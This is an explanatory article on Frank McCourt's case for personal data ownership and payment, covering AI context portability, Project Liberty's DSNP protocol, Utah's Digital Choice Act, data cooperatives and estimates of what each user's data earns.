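# Frank McCourt on Personal Data Ownership, Consent and AI Training Data

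## What does Frank McCourt say about personal data and AI?

Frank McCourt (born 1953) is an American businessman who argues that people should own their personal data, decide who may use it and receive some of the money it earns. He comes from a Boston construction family and made his career in property development. He owned the Los Angeles Dodgers baseball team from 2004 to 2012, and he now owns the French football club Olympique de Marseille and is executive chairman of his company, McCourt Global. In 2021 he founded Project Liberty, an initiative to give people ownership and control of their data. His book *Our Biggest Fight*, written with Michael Casey of the news site CoinDesk, came out in March 2024. McCourt traces his interest in the subject to his public divorce, which ended in a settlement in 2011. Confino reported in *What billionaire Frank McCourt saw online changed his life* (2024)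 that he had expected attention from Dodgers fans but not the venom, and that he came to see social media as "a weapon of character assassination".

Understanding McCourt's argument requires distinguishing between personal data, training data and AI context. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as her posts, messages, contacts, location and online behaviour. It includes her social graph, which is the record of her connections on a social network. Training data is the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns before people use it. Some training data is personal, but much of it, such as a chemistry textbook, is not. AI context is what a person tells an AI assistant, together with what the assistant stores about her. For example, if she mentions a bad knee to a chatbot on Monday, it may use that context on Friday to give her an exercise plan that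 spares the knee.

Scraping is the automated copying of large amounts of material from websites, usually without asking the people it concerns. Companies used it for price monitoring and market research long before the AI boom. *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says demand for training datasets has made scraping more common than ever. People whose old forum posts end up in such a dataset typically aren't told and have no chance to refuse. *The Great Scrape*, an article in the California Law Review, says privacy law often protects information even when it is public.

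### Personhood and property

McCourt's argument starts with how much personal data reveals. He told Confino that someone asked to describe herself will list a few attributes, while the big platforms have mapped those and tens of thousands more. He called the result "our lived archive". He gave a fuller version of the argument in October 2025 at a conference named Govern or be Governed, where the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman was also speaking. *Frank McCourt on the value of personal data* is an approximate transcript that Zuckerman typed as he listened. Zuckerman does not endorse anything in it, and McCourt's wording may not be exact. McCourt asserts in the transcript that technology companies know people better than people know themselves.

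He then claims that the data shapes people as well as describing them. McCourt says companies use it to decide what people will read next and which advertisements will catch them in a weak moment, and he thinks this manipulation threatens free will. He concludes that the data belongs to the person in a stronger sense than a car or a bank balance does. In Zuckerman's notes, he calls it "our personhood, our digital DNA". At an event at the University of California, Los Angeles, in April 2024, he said that people would never think they did not own their physical being and should start to think the same of their "digital being" (Cho, 2024, *Firm executive Frank McCourt talks data ownership, new book at technology event*).

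The other half of McCourt's argument is that companies have grown rich on personal data, so it must be worth something, and the people it comes from should get a share. Confino reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, took in $131.9 billion from advertising in 2023. McCourt told the 2025 conference that the stock-market value of technology companies proves the data is valuable, and that each person's data has value on its own, not only in aggregate. This is the least rigorous part of his case, because a company's valuation also reflects its software, staff and hold on advertisers, and a very large total is little guide to what one person's share of the data would sell for.

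McCourt concludes from personhood and value together that control of one's data is a human right "and also a property right". These two rights partly conflict, because people can sell their property but are not usually supposed to be able to sign away a human right, which they have whether or not there is a market for it. His comparison with the body therefore supports control over data better than it supports trade in data, since most people who would say they own their bodies do not mean that they might sell them. Zuckerman's notes record no attempt to reconcile the two rights. Lawyers have other objections to treating data as property, but McCourt's case is moral and political, and he does not argue it from legal doctrine in the talk or the Fortune interview.

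In the internet McCourt described to Confino, users would write their own terms of use, and a company that accepted those terms would get access to their information. Someone shopping for a particular product might choose to sell her data to advertisers for a while. McCourt and Casey write in *Our Biggest Fight* that companies, charities and anyone else who wants the data "should offer us something in return". McCourt compares the present bargain to an imaginary firm's offer of free stamps for life in exchange for reading all your letters and putting cameras in every room of your house. Nobody would accept that offer, he says, yet people accept its equivalent online.

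He also wants people to be able to take their data with them when they leave a service, which is called data portability. He compares this to keeping a telephone number. McCourt's brother founded a telecommunications company, RCN, in 1993, and McCourt recalls that customers were reluctant to join because they would lose their old numbers. He argues that once people could keep their numbers when they switched, telephone companies had to compete for them. He told the 2025 audience that he was puzzled that people did not object as strongly to leaving their social graph behind.

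McCourt does not expect legislation alone to bring this about. He told Confino that he doubted any government could "regulate us out of this mess", and that new technology would have to come first. At the 2025 conference he said European laws such as the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, were fine, but asked why engineers should not build the same priorities into the technology. Project Liberty is trying to do this with DSNP, a set of open rules for social networks. He does think the state is needed for one task, getting back the personal data that companies already hold. New technology might solve the problem "moving forward", he said, but people should be able to recover their archives too.

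### From language models to AI agents

McCourt has applied this argument to AI since at least November 2023, a year after ChatGPT launched. In a CNBC interview that month, he said there were "basically five companies that have all the data", according to Kharpal in *A growing number of tech execs, including Frank McCourt*. He did not name the companies. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need enormous amounts of data, so he thinks the companies that already hold it will win and everyone else will build small things on their platforms. He called generative AI "a fancy name for a more powerful usage of our data".

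This forecast is mostly about competition. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, made a similar complaint to CNBC, saying that only a handful of companies had the resources to build such models. Newsio's *A growing number of tech execs think AI is giving Big Tech* (2023) also carried her remarks. Whittaker spoke of resources in general, while McCourt focused on data. His remedy of returning data to individuals would open the market if data is what keeps rivals out, but it would help much less if the obstacle is the cost of computing.

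By October 2025, McCourt's attention had shifted to the data people give AI systems while using them. He told his audience not to think of AI and social media differently. He said the earlier web had exploited people's social graph and personal information, and that the equivalent in AI would be their AI context. "That information should be ours, not the company's," he said, according to Zuckerman's notes, and people should be able to move it between platforms. The parallel with telephone numbers is fairly close here. Someone who has spent a year telling one assistant about her work, health and children has to start again with a rival, and may stay for that reason alone.

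Portable AI context would not do much about training data. If a user takes her context to another assistant, the model she leaves behind still contains whatever it learned from her old posts, or from her conversations if the company trained on those. Zuckerman agreed with McCourt about context but thought AI far more centralising than social media had been. If so, a user who is free to move her context might still have very few assistants to choose from.

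McCourt also said in that talk that the web was changing from one of apps to an "agentic" one, in which people delegate tasks to AI agents, and that such a change briefly makes it easier to alter the direction of technology. In *Personal data is the new battleground for democracy*, a February 2026 op-ed for POLITICO Europe, McCourt (2026) warned about people giving agents "sweeping permissions" to act for them. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that can deal with other agents without much supervision. He feared that this would expose people to harm and coordinated manipulation. An advocate of data ownership has reason to worry, because an agent that can answer email and make payments needs access to the mailbox and the bank account, and so to much more personal data than anyone types into a chatbot.

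McCourt timed the op-ed for the Munich Security Conference and called control over personal data the central source of power in the modern world. He argued that AI systems should be open-source, transparent, and governed by the public sector and civil society. They should also give people "real choices" about how their data is used and a share of the wealth their online activity produces. He did not explain what would count as a real choice or when a company would have to offer one.

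At the conference, he gave a video interview on the same themes. In its summary, GZERO Media (2026) raised the possibility of "sovereign" AI agents acting as fiduciaries, which would have a duty to put their owner's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. This was the outlet's question, not a quotation from McCourt. The idea would fit with much of what he says about ownership, but the op-ed published the same week presents agents mainly as a danger.

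In Washington in April 2026, McCourt described the AI platforms as "surveillance-based, centralized, autocratic and exploitative", according to Semafor's *Billionaire philanthropist warns US democracy ‘won’t survive’ AI race* (2026), and said that democracy would not survive this type of technology. "We need to own ourselves," he added. He rejected the idea that competition with China leaves no time for such concerns, and compared releasing an AI product before making it safe to opening an airport and calling in the engineers once planes had started to crash. He had used nearly the same language in 2023, when he told CNBC that generative AI was "centralized, autocratic surveillance technology". Over those years he extended the criticism from the data behind language models to AI context, then to agents, and finally to the political system as a whole.

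### Scraping and consent to training

McCourt says little about how AI companies obtain training data, and only in general terms. He comes closest in the CNBC interview, but there he was talking about who would profit from the data rather than whether anyone had agreed to its use. In the Fortune interview, the 2025 talk as Zuckerman recorded it, and the 2026 op-ed, he does not mention scraping, say whether a company should need permission to train a model on someone's posts, or discuss copyright and fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

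His idea of user-written terms is harder to extend to AI training when the data is scraped. A social network could accept users' terms when they sign up, but a company that scrapes a public website has no such relationship with the people who wrote the posts and may not know who they are. Someone would have to attach the terms to the data itself or pass a law requiring scrapers to look for them before they could bind the company, and McCourt specifies neither in these statements.

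### The Coalition for Pro-Human AI

Groups McCourt works with use more detailed language on training data. On 15 September 2026 he and his allies launched the Coalition for Pro-Human AI, with more than 50 member organisations according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Membership had passed 60 by mid-November, according to Reisman's *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human* (2026). McCourt is one of five co-founders. The others are Tomicah Tillemann, the coalition's chief executive; Lara Galinsky, its executive director; Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI; and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact. The steering committee also includes the Canadian AI institute Mila and the philanthropic organisation Omidyar. Members include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital, AI Safety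 Asia and the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford.

This alliance, which calls itself the Pro-Human AI Coalition online, is concerned with more than data ownership. In its statement of purpose, it calls for AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair" and complains that a handful of corporations are deciding "who owns our memories and data" and who captures the value, but it does not name a particular right over data. Its five areas of work are policy, the design of AI systems, cooperation among countries other than the US and China, public messaging, and markets. McCourt's ideas seem to belong mainly under design, where the aim is a safe, open and fair architecture.

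*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a separate document from March of that year whose signatories include several of the same people and organisations, calls for people to have power over their personal data, including the right to see, correct and delete it. The right to delete would cover "AI training sets, and derived inferences", the latter meaning conclusions a system has drawn about someone from her data. This is more concrete than anything in McCourt's own remarks above, but it would take effect after a company has collected the data, whereas McCourt wants companies to accept people's terms beforehand. The data clause also doesn't mention ownership or payment.

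Project Liberty Institute, the initiative's non-profit research and policy body, signed the declaration, as did Tillemann, its president at the time. The Institute attached a note saying that some provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies would need more work, but it expressed no reservations about the clause on data.

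## How would people control their data in practice?

McCourt wants new technology to come before new laws, and Project Liberty has worked in that order. It released the first version of DSNP, its open rules for social networks, in September 2021, and version 1.3 three years later. The rules cover what a compatible system must let people do, such as create an identity, follow someone or publish a post, but leave the design of apps to others. DSNP needs a shared record, and Project Liberty runs it on Frequency, a blockchain. This is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single company can rewrite it.

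### Identity and permission

DSNP puts a user's account on the ledger, whereas on an ordinary social network the company controls the account and a user who leaves loses it. Each user has a number, called an identifier, and a secret cryptographic key that proves she controls it. The DSNP specification forbids any system from demanding her real identity before creating the number. With the key, she can publish under that number, let an app publish for her, or retire the number permanently.

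In practice the app does most of this when a user signs up. According to developer documentation on npm, a public library of software packages, a new user authorises an app to open her account. A single transaction on Frequency then creates the account and gives the app a set of permissions to act for her. Project Liberty Labs' *Frequency Access Actions* describes a sign-in service in which someone who already has an account only needs to approve the new app. This makes joining easier, but new users first grant permission while opening an account, and they may read the permission request about as closely as they read terms of service.

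Frequency's ledger stores the identifier, its keys, the permissions the user has given and her social graph. She can encrypt the list of people she follows or leave it public. Posts stay off the ledger. The app puts the text of a post at an ordinary web address and lists that address in a file with the addresses of other people's posts. The file sits on IPFS, a network that finds files by their content rather than their location, and the ledger holds a pointer to it. The listing also includes a hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing one word of the post would change the hash, so a reader can check that a copy from any source is genuine.

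An app needs the user's permission for each kind of action it takes in her name. She might let it publish posts and replies but not change whom she follows. DSNP's website describes this as control over "access to their data on a per-application basis", which is misleading. In the specification, the permission covers only writing, and "anyone on the network can read any user's data", although some of it may be encrypted. Encryption is the protocol's only way to keep an app from reading what is on the ledger, and public posts are not encrypted.

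Either the user or the app can end the app's permission at any time. After that, other apps should reject anything the app publishes under her number. Whatever it published while it had permission remains valid. DSNP's *Identity* chapter rules out retroactive withdrawal because apps would have to keep rechecking old posts. If the user regrets a post, she can issue a "tombstone", a notice that apps should treat the post as withdrawn, but she cannot delete the original entry. Even if she retires her identifier, the specification does not require a system to remove her stored data, though it allows this.

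### From one app to another, and then to an AI assistant

Suppose Ana uses a DSNP app to post publicly that she has started treatment for migraine. The protocol lets anyone check that the app had her permission and that nobody has altered the text. It does not limit what else the app records about her, such as her location or which posts she lingers on. The app does not have to put that information on the ledger, and only its terms or privacy law could restrict how the information is used. Ana also cannot take back what people have already learned from her post.

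Ana then moves to a second app, which DSNP handles well. Her identifier, the people she follows and her old posts are already on the network, so the second app needs only her permission to publish. She can cancel the first app's permission without its cooperation. This is close to the telephone-number portability that McCourt wants. However, the first app still has its own files on her, including anything it inferred from her behaviour. DSNP cannot make it erase them, so she would need a contract or a law for that.

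Next she wants an AI assistant to know her history. Any AI company, including the assistant's, can look up her public posts by her number without any permission on the ledger. But the assistant can't read the encrypted list of people she follows unless she decrypts it or hands over the key. The protocol enforces that choice, but she can make it only once for each reader. If she later cancels the assistant's permissions, it can no longer post for her or change whom she follows, but it may still have the list. Whether the company keeps her history, sells it or trains a model on it depends on its terms and the law.

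DSNP has no real equivalent of McCourt's idea that users should write their own terms of use. Users can attach labels to their posts, and someone could design one that meant "do not use for AI training". But the specification has no operation that makes a reader accept terms before getting the data, and each app decides which labels to trust. Such a label might still be useful as evidence of the user's wishes if a law required companies to respect them.

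If Ana's history were on a conventional platform, she might struggle to give it to the assistant. *Whose Data Is It, Anyway?* (Battelle, 2026) reports that in December 2026 LinkedIn stopped letting users download their contacts' email addresses, job titles and employers. Google announced that AI agents would have to register with it before they could read people's email and documents in Workspace. Both changes have a security rationale, since an agent with access to a mailbox can do a lot of damage. They also let the platform decide which assistants get the data. DSNP removes the platform's control over access, but it doesn't give anyone else control over access to public posts.

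### Crawlers and trained models

A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, could copy Ana's migraine post without asking her. DSNP gives her no protection against this, and its design makes posts easier to collect. The files that list posts must be publicly discoverable, and they use a format that DSNP's designers chose partly because it is quick to search. Frequency can also alert a program whenever a new batch arrives. A company gathering training data could therefore use the ledger to find each post.

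Whoever hosts the text has the best chance of stopping the crawler, since a host can refuse requests from crawlers it recognises. But that is the host's decision, and DSNP gives Ana no right to require it. If she tombstones the post, the crawler's operator can ignore the notice. The hash even works against her, because it lets the operator prove that its copy of the withdrawn post is authentic.

Ana has even less control if a company has already trained a model on the post. Cancelling permissions has no effect because the company never needed permission, and a tombstone doesn't remove what the model has learned. A court or regulator might order the company to drop the post from its dataset before training the next model, or to withdraw the current one. Neither order would recall the answers the model had already given or, if the company had released it openly, the copies other people had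 downloaded.

### How many people use it, and what people say they want

In January 2026 Project Liberty said it had secured data for more than 16 million users on Frequency. Its announcement does not define a user or name the apps they came from. An app can open a Frequency account as part of its own sign-up, so the total could include people who have never heard of Frequency. One person can also have several identifiers, and some accounts may no longer be in use. The figure is better evidence that apps can put many accounts on the ledger than that 16 million people chose to control their data this way.

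Project Liberty Institute has also tried to measure demand. The polling firm J.L. Partners conducted the institute's main survey in late 2023, questioning more than 14,000 adults aged 18 to 74 in Brazil, China, France, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. According to *People Want Control of Their Data* (2025), in the Project Liberty newsletter, 94% thought it important to be able to stop companies from passing their data to "marketers or third parties", and 91% thought it important to be able to make companies delete personal data on request.

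These percentages probably overstate how strongly people feel. Respondents can call an option important without giving anything up for it, and the reported results do not show how many would change apps to get it. In the same survey, 93% of Indians said they were concerned about how much personal information companies had, compared with only 43% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Many people evidently want to be able to avoid sharing their data, even though they are not especially worried about it.

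Neither of the two headline results is about AI training. The newsletter also reports a November 2024 Ipsos poll of 1,024 US residents, in which 85% thought AI would increase the risk of companies collecting and using their information without their knowledge. Seven in ten agreed that social media companies should make it easier to keep friends and followers when changing apps. DSNP is well suited to moving these connections. It does much less for the people who want to opt out of sharing or force deletion, because it leaves public posts open to everyone and cannot make a company erase its files.

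### The bid for TikTok

Buying TikTok's US operations would have immediately given Project Liberty far more users. Congress had passed a law forcing the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell them because it was concerned that the Chinese government might get access to Americans' data. According to Confino (2025), in *TikTok bidder calls $600 million EU fine latest example*, McCourt formed a consortium to buy them and announced what he called the People's Bid in January 2025. Kevin O'Leary of the television programme *Shark Tank* was an early investor, and Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian joined in March. Confino gives no total for the money the consortium had raised.

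The consortium wanted TikTok's roughly 170 million American users to opt in to the data they shared. Tillemann, then Project Liberty's president, said the group would also move the app to American-made technology that gave people control of their online experience. The plan promised users more than DSNP can provide, because an app's owner can decide not to collect someone's location or viewing habits, while a protocol can only govern what passes through it. But users would have had to trust the new owner to keep its promise, and McCourt objects elsewhere to that kind of dependence on a company.

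The bid failed, though the quality of its data policy may have had little to do with that. By May 2025 President Trump had twice extended the deadline for a sale, the Chinese government opposed a forced sale, and Confino reported that the matter could become part of a wider trade deal. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the US business. Its leading investors were the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and ByteDance kept a minority stake.

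### The Policy Blueprint and Utah's Digital Choice Act

A law can bind companies that would never adopt DSNP or sell to McCourt. In its 2024 Policy Blueprint, Project Liberty asked for a right to data portability, through amendments to legislation and rules from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for the government, to start work on an interoperability standard. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, praised the plan. The plan would let children and parents get content removed immediately, but only if it concerned minors, which is a narrower demand for deletion than the survey might suggest.

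Utah acted before the federal government with its Digital Choice Act, which passed the state House 64 to 1, according to Harvard's Ash Center, and became law in March 2025. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor, told Deseret News (2025) that delaying the Act until 1 July 2026 would give developers time to update their platforms. The version now in force, the Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), applies to social media companies with users in the state. If a user requests her personal data, the company must provide it, including her social graph, in a format that is portable as far as technically feasible. The Act's definition of a social graph includes her own posts and other people's public replies to them.

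Companies must also build an interface, based on an open protocol, through which users can share data between services and let third parties read their posts. The Act does not name DSNP or any other protocol. No company may send or receive a user's data through the interface without her consent, and platforms must give her a prominent way to grant it. They do not have to share their algorithms or anything they have inferred about her. The state's consumer protection division can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation, but it must enforce the Act within its existing budget.

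The Digital Choice Act's own chapter contains no right to deletion, although Project Liberty's *Why Utah’s Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America* says the law guarantees one. Utah's general consumer privacy law, which the Legislature amended in the same bill, lets people delete data they have given a company. It also lets them opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, so it comes closer than the Digital Choice Act to what the Institute's respondents said they wanted.

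In March 2026 John D. Johnson, a state senator, proposed a substitute bill in the Utah Legislature that would have repealed the Act before it took effect. Legislators instead passed Fiefia's amendments, which will apply from 1 July 2027. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) will let users choose which part of their data to move and require companies to hand over a copy or carry out a decision about consent within five business days.

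Legislators also removed other people's replies from the definition of a user's social graph, and required companies to get a person's consent before sharing her data as part of someone else's. If Ana's friend comments on the migraine post, Ana will no longer automatically be able to take the comment with her. This protects the friend but makes the record Ana takes less complete. It also shows that individual ownership is awkward when two people made the data together.

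Under another amendment, no social media company has to receive data through the interface. Project Liberty had compared the Act's interoperability with email, but email works across providers because they accept one another's messages. A large platform in Utah will have to let Ana's posts go to a rival service but can refuse posts from it, so the law should help people leave for a new service more than it helps them talk to friends who stay behind.

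In March 2025, Fiefia had heard of no legal action against the Act, and no lawsuit seems to have been filed since. It is too early to tell how well platforms are complying.

### Other states and AI

South Dakota's governor signed a similar law on 10 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). According to BillTrack50 (2026), users there will be able to choose types of data and date ranges or request continuous exports, and platforms again do not have to import anything. At least eight other states considered bills that year. Those in California, Minnesota and New York were still under consideration in the spring, according to Pluribus News' *States want to let social media users take their data with them*. *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending* (Stout, 2026), which is sceptical of the trend, also lists Virginia and New Hampshire.

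NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that the South Dakota bill faced "insurmountable constitutional hurdles" and misunderstood how people use social media. A user may not want her professional contacts on LinkedIn to mix with her family photographs on Instagram. That would be a serious objection to automatic merging, but an export that she requests and can limit to certain kinds of data does not force her to combine anything.

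Utah's Act does not mention AI. A typical chatbot falls outside its definition of a social media service, which requires users to have visible profiles and interact with one another. An AI company could still be one of the third parties that receive data through the interface, so the Act gives Ana a legal way to send her posts from a large platform to an AI assistant. The Act's consent rule covers only transfers through that interface, so it does not stop a crawler from copying a public page or a platform from training its own model on what its users write.

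California's bill would go further than Utah's law by also covering companies that deploy AI models. Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat in the State Assembly, would model the bill on Utah's law, Oxford (2026) reported in *California Looks at Utah Approach to Online Data*. Companies that deploy AI models would have to let users send their "contextual data" directly to other models, according to CalMatters' *Digital Choice Act* page. BillTrack50 describes this data as including what users tell a model, their interactions with it and the data these generate, which is close to what McCourt means by AI context. However, the definition excludes trade secrets, and a company might argue that these include the conclusions an assistant has drawn about a user, which are the most useful part of its profile of them.

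## What is a "fair data economy", and what would people be paid?

McCourt wants people to control their data and share in the money it earns. Project Liberty Institute calls an economy in which they do both a "fair data economy". Fehlinger, Bell and colleagues (2024) set out the Institute's plan in *Toward a Fair Data Economy*, which they wrote after six online sessions with an 18-member task force. It included Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize that year, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation and Joachim Schwerin of the European Commission.

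McCourt and Tillemann signed the foreword. They want people to have "access to the economic value they create online" and describe a "multi-trillion-dollar opportunity". The rest of the report gives the Institute's views. According to a disclaimer, members' participation "does not imply endorsement" of everything in it, so a recommendation is not evidence of what a member such as Acemoglu believes.

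### The plan and its picture of 2040

The 17 recommendations cover new businesses, digital infrastructure (where DSNP belongs), policy and investment. Members agreed strongly that competition policy and regulation would not be enough by themselves, which is close to McCourt's view. The Institute wants governments to invest in infrastructure, write data ownership into law and let companies test new business models under regulators' supervision.

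Fehlinger and colleagues describe the goal by following a fictional woman named Anjana through a day in 2040. She hears about a health AI cooperative to which 724 million people in 71 countries have contributed data, including anonymised DNA samples. The contributors keep a stake in any medical advance that results. In the evening she checks her investments in "data trust funds", which pool people's data rights and pay a return. The story does not include the amount she earns from her own data.

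The task force estimated that the fair data economy would be a multi-trillion-dollar market by 2040. Fehlinger and colleagues don't show how it reached this figure, and they recommend commissioning a study of the economic impact. Even if the estimate is right, it covers what companies could sell, and most of that money might never reach the people who supplied the data.

### Recommendation 13 and the proposed fund

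Recommendation 13 deals directly with ownership. The Institute wanted an international group of experts to write a model framework in 2025, building on existing law and adding new rules where necessary. The framework would have to cover individual and collective rights, the ownership of derived data, and ways to share the value when someone uses the data, "particularly in training AI systems". The experts would also draft model legislation, including rules for running data trusts and cooperatives. A few jurisdictions would then try out the framework before the Institute promoted it internationally.

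Derived data may be the hardest part. If an app works out from Ana's posts and sleeping hours that her migraines are getting worse, she supplied the facts and the company did the analysis. An ownership law would have to give ownership of the conclusion to one of them or divide it between them. A trained AI model raises the same problem with data from millions of people. Fehlinger and colleagues list the question for the experts but do not suggest an answer.

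The Institute does not appear to have published either the framework or the draft legislation. Project Liberty Institute's account of its work on the task force's recommendations, *Responsible AI and Data Take Center Stage* (2025), describes meetings with investors and does not mention a model law. A bill on the subject, the draft *Wyoming Personal Data Ownership Act* (2026), reached the committee stage in July 2026, but it has no evident connection with the Institute.

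The report also proposes a venture capital fund of $200 million to $500 million, though the Institute recommended only "investigating" it within two years. That period ended in November 2026, apparently without a launch.

The Institute has concentrated on persuading existing investors instead. In *PLI and Partners Convene $4.4T to Drive Responsible Investment*, Fehlinger (2025) described a summit whose participants managed or advised on $4.4 trillion. That figure covers their whole portfolios, and Fehlinger does not report that they committed any of it to fair data companies. Project Liberty Institute's later *Pioneering VC Survey* covered 56 venture capital investors.

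### How a data cooperative would bargain

The Institute has looked more closely at data cooperatives, member-owned bodies that manage and bargain over pooled data. For *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 experts. Members of a cooperative vote on how it uses and sells their data, or delegate the decision, whereas in a data trust, trustees decide for them.

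Suppose 200,000 people with migraine, including Ana, form a cooperative and deposit their symptom diaries. They vote to allow the diaries to be used for medical AI research but not for insurance pricing. The cooperative checks that the diaries are genuine and offers an AI developer a licence to train on them. Ana can opt out of this deal and remain a member. If the developer offers too little, the cooperative can withhold all the participating members' diaries at once, a threat Ana could not make alone. Members can divide the fee or spend it on something they all want, such as an analysis of which treatments work.

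This threat is weak if the developer can get similar data elsewhere. Salus.coop, a health data cooperative in Catalonia, had that problem. Nicole and colleagues report that pharmaceutical companies had already acquired the profitable data. Salus could add data on air quality and members' social and economic circumstances, which may give early warning of ill health, but the companies would not buy it because they saw no way to profit from it. Driver's Seat, a cooperative for ride-hailing drivers, could not sustain itself financially, although most of its services continue under a different legal structure.

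Vana, a start-up that came out of MIT, has attracted many more people. Contributors to its data pools decide together who may run computations on the data, though Vana is not a cooperative. Vana scores each contribution on qualities such as authenticity and uniqueness to set the contributor's share of the income. In April 2024 it launched a way for Reddit users to pool their data and sell it to AI companies, or to Reddit itself. More than a million people had contributed to Vana's pools by September 2025, according to Axios' *New wallet app lets users store their own training data* (2025), and a typical payout was a few dollars.

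### What a share of the revenue would come to

Reddit licenses its users' writing to AI developers, so its revenue offers a partial test of McCourt's claim that each person's data is valuable on its own. The company reported $140 million of "other revenue" for 2025, which is mainly data licensing, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The table divides this and two other totals by Reddit's average weekly visitors (471.6 million) and average daily visitors (121.4 million) in the last quarter of 2025.

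| Reddit in 2025 | Total | Per weekly visitor | Per daily visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other revenue, mainly data licensing | $140 million | $0.30 | $1.15 |
| Advertising revenue | $2,063 million | $4.37 | $16.99 |
| Net profit | $530 million | $1.12 | $4.36 |

Licensing income has grown since then, but it would still amount to little per user. EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) gives total revenue of $895 million for the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that $847 million of this came from advertising. At the same rate every quarter, the remaining $48 million would come to about $1.50 a year for each daily visitor.

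An equal split would underpay the people who write most of the posts. About 58% of daily visitors in late 2025 were not logged in, so they were probably only reading. If Reddit divided the $140 million among its 50.7 million logged-in daily visitors, each would get $2.76. That split would still leave out former users whose posts remain in the archive. The $140 million licensing figure also excludes anything AI companies copied without paying, and any profit they made from the data they bought.

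The advertising figure, by contrast, includes much more than the value of data. Advertisers pay for people's attention and for space beside other people's posts, and Reddit has to cover its staff and running costs from the same revenue. Reddit earned $10.79 from each daily visitor in the US in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.31 from each one elsewhere. That gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone's data has a similar intrinsic value, although part of it arises because Reddit records licensing income where the buyer is based.

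Meta takes in more per person. Its advertising revenue in 2023 was $131.9 billion, or about $41 for each of the roughly 3.2 billion people who used its apps daily at the end of that year. That figure is before costs, and it again includes the value of attention.

A bolder claim associated with McCourt is that data ownership could bring about the largest redistribution of wealth in history. Present revenues are far too small to support it. Meta's entire advertising revenue in 2023 was less than a tenth of the roughly $1.4 trillion that the US Social Security system paid in benefits that year. The claim would be more plausible if people received part ownership of the companies. Anna Kazlauskas, Vana's creator, told Axios that people whose data helped train a model should own it, but a few dollars from a data pool is far less than ownership.

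There are also ways to share the proceeds of AI without data ownership. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in August 2025, describes proposals for higher taxes on AI or a basic income funded by AI companies, and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a leading supporter of spreading the wealth. Such a scheme could pay people who had never posted anything, and nobody would need to work out whose posts had improved a model.

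### Why one person's data sells for so little

One person's data usually adds very little to a large AI model. Suppose a developer would pay $100 million for the posts of 100 million people, and each doubling of the number of people adds the same amount of value. The posts are then worth $1 a person on average, but the last person to join adds only about 5.4 cents. A developer negotiating with people one at a time need not pay the last person more than that, because it is all the developer would lose without her data. A group that can withhold everyone's data could ask for up to $1 each, about 18 times as much.

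The numbers are invented, but the gap appears whenever extra data brings diminishing returns. Primavera de Filippi, one of the experts Nicole and colleagues interviewed, said, "The business model of individual data is not a good business model." She thought collective data was better, as long as its owners bargained together and buyers could verify it.

McCourt's claim is more convincing outside AI training. A carmaker may pay to find the one person about to buy a car, and a medical researcher may badly need the records of a patient with a rare disease. Ana's AI context is also useful by itself, because it lets an assistant help her in particular. But most of that value is to Ana, and a stranger might not pay much for it.

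Prices can be low for another reason: one person's data may reveal other people's. Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asu Ozdaglar worked out the consequences in *Too Much Data* (2022), using a model of a platform that buys data from people whose characteristics are correlated. The least a person will accept depends on how much more the platform would learn about her if she sold:

*price = value she places on her privacy × (what the platform knows if she sells − what it knows if she refuses)*

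Say Ana would want $50 to reveal everything about her health, but her sister has already sold data from which a company can infer 80% of it. Refusing would protect only the remaining 20%, so Ana would now accept $10. She cares about her privacy as much as before, but she has lost most of it. Giving Ana ownership of her data would not help, because her sister sold only her own data.

Acemoglu and his co-authors find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and that under some conditions people would be better off with no data market at all. They suggest a trusted intermediary that would alter the data before the platform received it, so that people who sold their data did not expose those who had refused. Their argument applies more directly to advertising and AI context than to training, since the developer of a language model is usually trying to learn from Ana's writing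 in general, not to find out about her health. Still, Acemoglu is one of the Institute's best-known advisers, so the finding that a market in personal data can leave people worse off is awkward for its plan.

### Data as labour

Supporters of payment reply that low prices partly reflect weak bargaining power. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued that technology companies treat data as a free by-product of using their services, when it is the product of people's work. A few large companies collect data from billions of unorganised people, who have little choice but to accept what they are offered. The paper proposes, among other remedies, data unions that could negotiate for their members and organise them to withhold data.

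In the example above, a union might raise the payment from five cents towards $1. It could also ask Ana and her sister to agree on a common policy, though this would work only if both were members. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026) is a related policy framework that would let people join associations to protect their digital rights, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *New Study Proposes Creation of Data Rights Associations to Counteract AI Abuses*. Cochrane, a senior fellow at the Institute for Family Studies, convened the working group that produced the framework.

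However, Reddit's accounts suggest a limit to what a union could win. Reddit already sells access to its users' posts as a single collection, so the 30 cents per weekly visitor is roughly what collective bargaining has achieved, though Reddit keeps the money. A users' union might get that income, but to raise it much further it would have to stop developers from getting the same text without paying.

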